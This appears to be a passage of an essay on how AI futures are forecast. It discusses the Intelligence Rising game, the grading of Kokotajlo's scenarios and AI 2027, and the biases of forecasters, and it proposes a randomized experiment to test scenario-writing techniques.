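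Avin also thought that realistic role-plays were missing, and he helped to develop one called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies, race to build advanced AI. Each turn, a team takes up to two political actions of any kind and divides its research effort between branches of a "technology tree", which shows the earlier advances that each new one depends on. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others', and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die.

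The facilitators believe that the game can greatly change what players think. In their experience, players arrived fairly confident about how AI would develop, came to appreciate how uncertain it was, and became more willing to discuss AI that transforms society. If this is right, the game affects both the content of players' views and their confidence in them. But these impressions come from three people who designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 of the games included players who worked on AI or were training to, and who had probably met these ideas before. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits and mention a separate study of players, based on surveys and interviews, that had not yet appeared.

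The facilitators also noticed that players talked about privacy, disinformation and bias in the early turns and about catastrophic risks later, which they see as a broadening of perspective. However, the game's technology tree leads to increasingly powerful AI, so players would have had to talk about greater dangers even if their perspective had not broadened.

The game Intelligence Rising keeps firms and states in its futures, because without them some players would have no role. Its designers made AI progress fast partly so that the geopolitical situation would stay relatively familiar. This is practical in a game that lasts four or five hours, but it means that players mostly practise imagining faster AI among today's great powers. Players often resisted a future in which one company became rich enough to control what came next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may have been sound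 economics or a failure to imagine something unlike current experience, and they cite the East India Company as a precedent for such a company.

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, mainly to make players consider that AI might advance sooner than they expected. They were surprised when the faster pace turned out to be closer to reality than those estimates. But the game focused on large companies and gave only a minor role to start-ups, which went on to lead much of the field.

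### A scenario from 2021

In 2021, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed AI scenario that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explains that he wrote what seemed the most plausible events for each year, then built the next year on them. He did not expect every detail to come true.

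This procedure works forward in time, unlike backcasting, and it doesn't require the writer to question a worldview or consider collapse. It can still lead far from the present because each year builds on an imagined one, as each ring of a futures wheel builds on the ring before.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), someone other than Kokotajlo graded every prediction for the first three years.

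| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Kokotajlo was completely right on 54 per cent of the predictions. His share of correct predictions fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024. A decline is to be expected when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before, but the numbers are small enough that chance may have played a part. The grader's published totals are 8 ambiguous and 6 incorrect predictions, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.

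The grader found these results impressive, and they probably are. It is hard to say how impressive, because the predictions had no probabilities and some were much easier than others. Nobody graded a simple scenario for comparison, such as one in which every trend of 2021 continued at the same rate.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of Kokotajlo's next scenario, lists three of his misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. A writer can evidently be right about what AI will do and still be wrong about how it will affect society.

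### AI 2027 and its pace

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027 in April 2025. It describes AI progress from 2025 through 2027, and Kokotajlo says they wrote it in much the same way as the earlier scenario. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for such a detailed scenario. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is unlikely. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, meaning he thought progress was about as likely to be faster as slower.

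Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). Across the quantities they could measure, progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, a development that the scenario places in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would take about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65) and arrive in May 2028.

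The average combines very different quantities. AI Futures Project found that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Its best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it was very unsure because companies disclose so little.

In a reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, the scenario's authors said that the critic had misread a score of 80 per cent as the result for AI companies' revenue, when it was an average of revenue and company valuations. They added that revenue alone was ahead of the scenario and had moved further ahead since the grading.

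The other component was "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up AI research. It had scored only 17 per cent, mostly because the authors had revised their estimate of its level, not of how fast it was rising. AI Futures Project concedes that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, because a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down had not yet come out. A pace score therefore depends on estimates of both the starting and later values, and correcting either can change the score even if actual AI progress is the same.

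The authors graded their own forecasts, which is a weakness, although they published an unflattering number and answered criticism of it. A larger limitation is that a scenario's accuracy about the pace of AI progress has little to do with its accuracy about society. Computing power, revenue and valuations don't indicate whether people still live on wages or which taxes a government can collect. A scenario could be three years too early about AI taking over most office work and still be right about what happens to office workers. It could also predict the pace correctly but fail to describe the society that results.

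AI Futures Project commented on the scenario's qualitative predictions without scoring them numerically. One prediction was that advertisements in mid-2025 would promote AI agents that can order a burrito through a delivery app. It assumes that restaurants, shoppers and apps stay as they are, which is sensible for a date a few months ahead. Success in a scenario's first year is therefore weak evidence that its predictions will be accurate for the years in which institutions might change.

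Outside graders have examined another detailed forecast, *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. The grader also made it harder to change the standard later by stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict, and graders of scenarios could easily do the same.

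### Which way forecasters err

People who forecast AI do not consistently err in one direction. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters both underestimated AI benchmark results over the next few years.

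For 2025, however, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overshot on benchmarks, though its author doesn't think they should revise their views much. Epoch AI also explains that someone can expect human-level AI later than others do without expecting slower progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI.

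The blog Planned Obsolescence reviews predictions its author registered in December 2024 for the end of 2025. They were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI revenue. Revenue depends on how much people use and pay for AI, so it is a little closer to social change than a test score is. AI 2027 also underestimated revenue. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that forecasters can overestimate AI's test scores and underestimate how quickly people will adopt it.

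Beliefs about what AI can't do may be as vulnerable to familiarity bias as beliefs about society. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions for that year as they stood in August. The author had been 80 per cent confident that AI with only generic software around it would not play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. The author now considers this prediction falsified, because one AI model finished a Pokémon game in May and another finished a different one in June, in about 50 hours. If the verdict stands, the prediction has a Brier score of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Unlike a graded paragraph in a scenario, this score can be combined with others to check whether the forecaster is generally overconfident.

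Researchers call a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the events she gives an 80 per cent chance happen. In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that there are not enough resolved forecasts about artificial general intelligence to check calibration. They also find too little independent validation of the most influential models, and recommend comparing predictions with outcomes as they arrive.

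Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting of their report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. This is a reason to check individual claims against their sources. The conclusion about missing forecasts is still fairly safe, because nobody can have a record of correct forecasts about an event that has not happened.

The review also shows how much wording can affect forecasts. In the expert survey it uses, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour is 2116. The second description includes economic deployment as well as capability, which explains some of the gap, but probably not all 69 years. Anyone comparing the accuracy of two methods would have to give both groups of forecasters identically worded statements.

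### Why these records cannot credit a method

Kokotajlo's record may reflect his method, his knowledge of AI or good luck. He played a leading part in both scenarios that have been graded in detail, so there is no way to separate the effect of his method from that of his knowledge. Another well-informed person might have done as well in 2021 with a list of trends, and a less informed person using his method might have done much worse.

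Selection adds to the problem, since people looked back at *What 2026 Looks Like* because it seemed to have done well. Suppose 100 people had written such scenarios in 2021 and each had a 2 per cent chance of matching Kokotajlo's score by luck. The chance that at least one would match it is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and readers would mostly hear about that one. *AI 2027* is a better test in this respect, because it was famous before anyone could grade it.

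Counting predictions instead of scenarios does not help much, because the 35 graded predictions all come from one story and many depend on the same assumption about how fast AI would improve. If that assumption had been badly wrong, a dozen predictions might have failed together.

The records are also too short to show whether a writer who questions whether wages and firms will still exist in 2045 is more accurate than one who assumes they will. The grades cover three years for one scenario and one year for the other, and most institutions would have lasted that long whatever AI did. *The Age of Em* doesn't provide evidence either, because nobody has built the brain emulations it describes.

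Kokotajlo's results are good evidence that an informed person can say useful things about AI several years ahead, which many people would have doubted in 2021. They support continuing to write and grade detailed scenarios, but they include no comparison with causal layered analysis, a futures wheel or any other method.

### A test that could separate method from writer

An experiment could make that comparison by randomly assigning people to use a method or not. With enough people, knowledge and talent would be roughly balanced between the groups. The following design tests one technique, such as causal layered analysis, on the future in the baseline scenario.

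1. Every writer receives the same short briefing on AI and the same task, which is to describe an ordinary week in a rich country in 2045, when AI systems do most office work.
2. The organisers assign writers at random to the technique or to free writing. Both groups get three hours, a facilitator and the same word limit.
3. All writers must cover how people get an income, who organises production, what governments do, what happens to the sick, and how quickly life is changing.
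4. Before and after the session, writers give probabilities for the same set of dated statements.
5. Two coders who do not know which group a text came from read it separately and count the features that it keeps from the present without giving a reason.

Because the topics are required, a writer cannot lower her count by leaving out governments. The topics correspond to wages, firms, states, human patients and human-paced change, so each text can score from 0 to 5. The baseline scenario would score 5. A text that gave a reason for keeping national governments, such as their control of the police, would score one point less than a text that simply mentioned them.

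The coders should also record how many features a text changes. A technique that taught people to defend the present and one that helped them imagine something else might both be worthwhile, but without this count they would look the same.

Keeping the coders blind will be hard, because a text full of myths and metaphors may reveal that its writer used causal layered analysis. An editor could remove the method's vocabulary first, and the coders could guess each text's group at the end to show whether this worked. The coders would also need to practise until they agreed. When Barnett and colleagues selected papers for their review, two of them screened abstracts in batches of 50 until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Coders who must decide whether a sentence counts as a reason will probably agree less often.

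The number of writers depends on how small an effect the organisers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual texts vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the technique has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. For *d* = 0.5, the formula gives 62.7 writers per group, and a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation raises this to 64. If the standard deviation were 1.2 features, 64 writers per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the average from 3.5 unexplained features to 2.9.

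| Difference in standard deviations | Writers per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 176 |
| 0.2 | 394 |

These numbers are for people working alone, but most foresight techniques are group exercises. People who have talked together for three hours will write similar texts, so each additional member adds less information. If groups had five members and a fifth of the variation between texts came from which group a writer was in, each side would need 1.8 times as many people, or about 115, which would take 24 groups. If each group wrote one joint scenario instead, each side would need 64 groups.

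The results would be more useful with a third set of writers, who would write freely but be told to keep a feature of today's world only if they can explain why it should last. Derbyshire and colleagues found that asking for surprising values instead of plausible ones was enough to widen people's estimates. If this one instruction changed scenarios as much as three hours of causal layered analysis, an organisation could use it instead of holding a workshop.

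The results on content and confidence could appear within a year. Three groups of 64 writers would produce 192 texts, and two coders spending 15 minutes each on every text would need 96 hours in total. The organisers would know immediately whether the technique had changed writers' probabilities, but not whether it had made those probabilities more accurate.

Some of the dated statements could also resolve within a year, such as one that a European country will pass a special tax on AI systems. But accuracy over one year would be a poor guide to accuracy over twenty. Suppose 20 statements each predict a change in some institution. Writers who did not use the technique give each change a 2 per cent chance, and writers who used it give each a 10 per cent chance.

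| Changes that happen | Brier score at 2 per cent | Brier score at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.096 | 0.090 |

The free writers do better than the others if one institution changes, but worse if two do. To solve this, the organisers would need many more statements, on subjects that do not all depend on the pace of AI, and would have to repeat the experiment in different years. Recruiting a thousand writers wouldn't be enough, because they would all be forecasting the same 20 events. Statements for 2032 would give a somewhat better test, but those for 2045 can't be checked until then. Even then, there will be only one outcome to compare them with, so a method could do well or badly because of a single war or invention.

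Researchers might get an earlier indication from language models, which two of the papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed already used to write scenarios. A model trained only on text from before 1995 could write scenarios for 2020 with and without a technique, and researchers could score the results immediately. They would have to make sure that the training data contained no later text. The model may also respond to the technique quite differently from a person.
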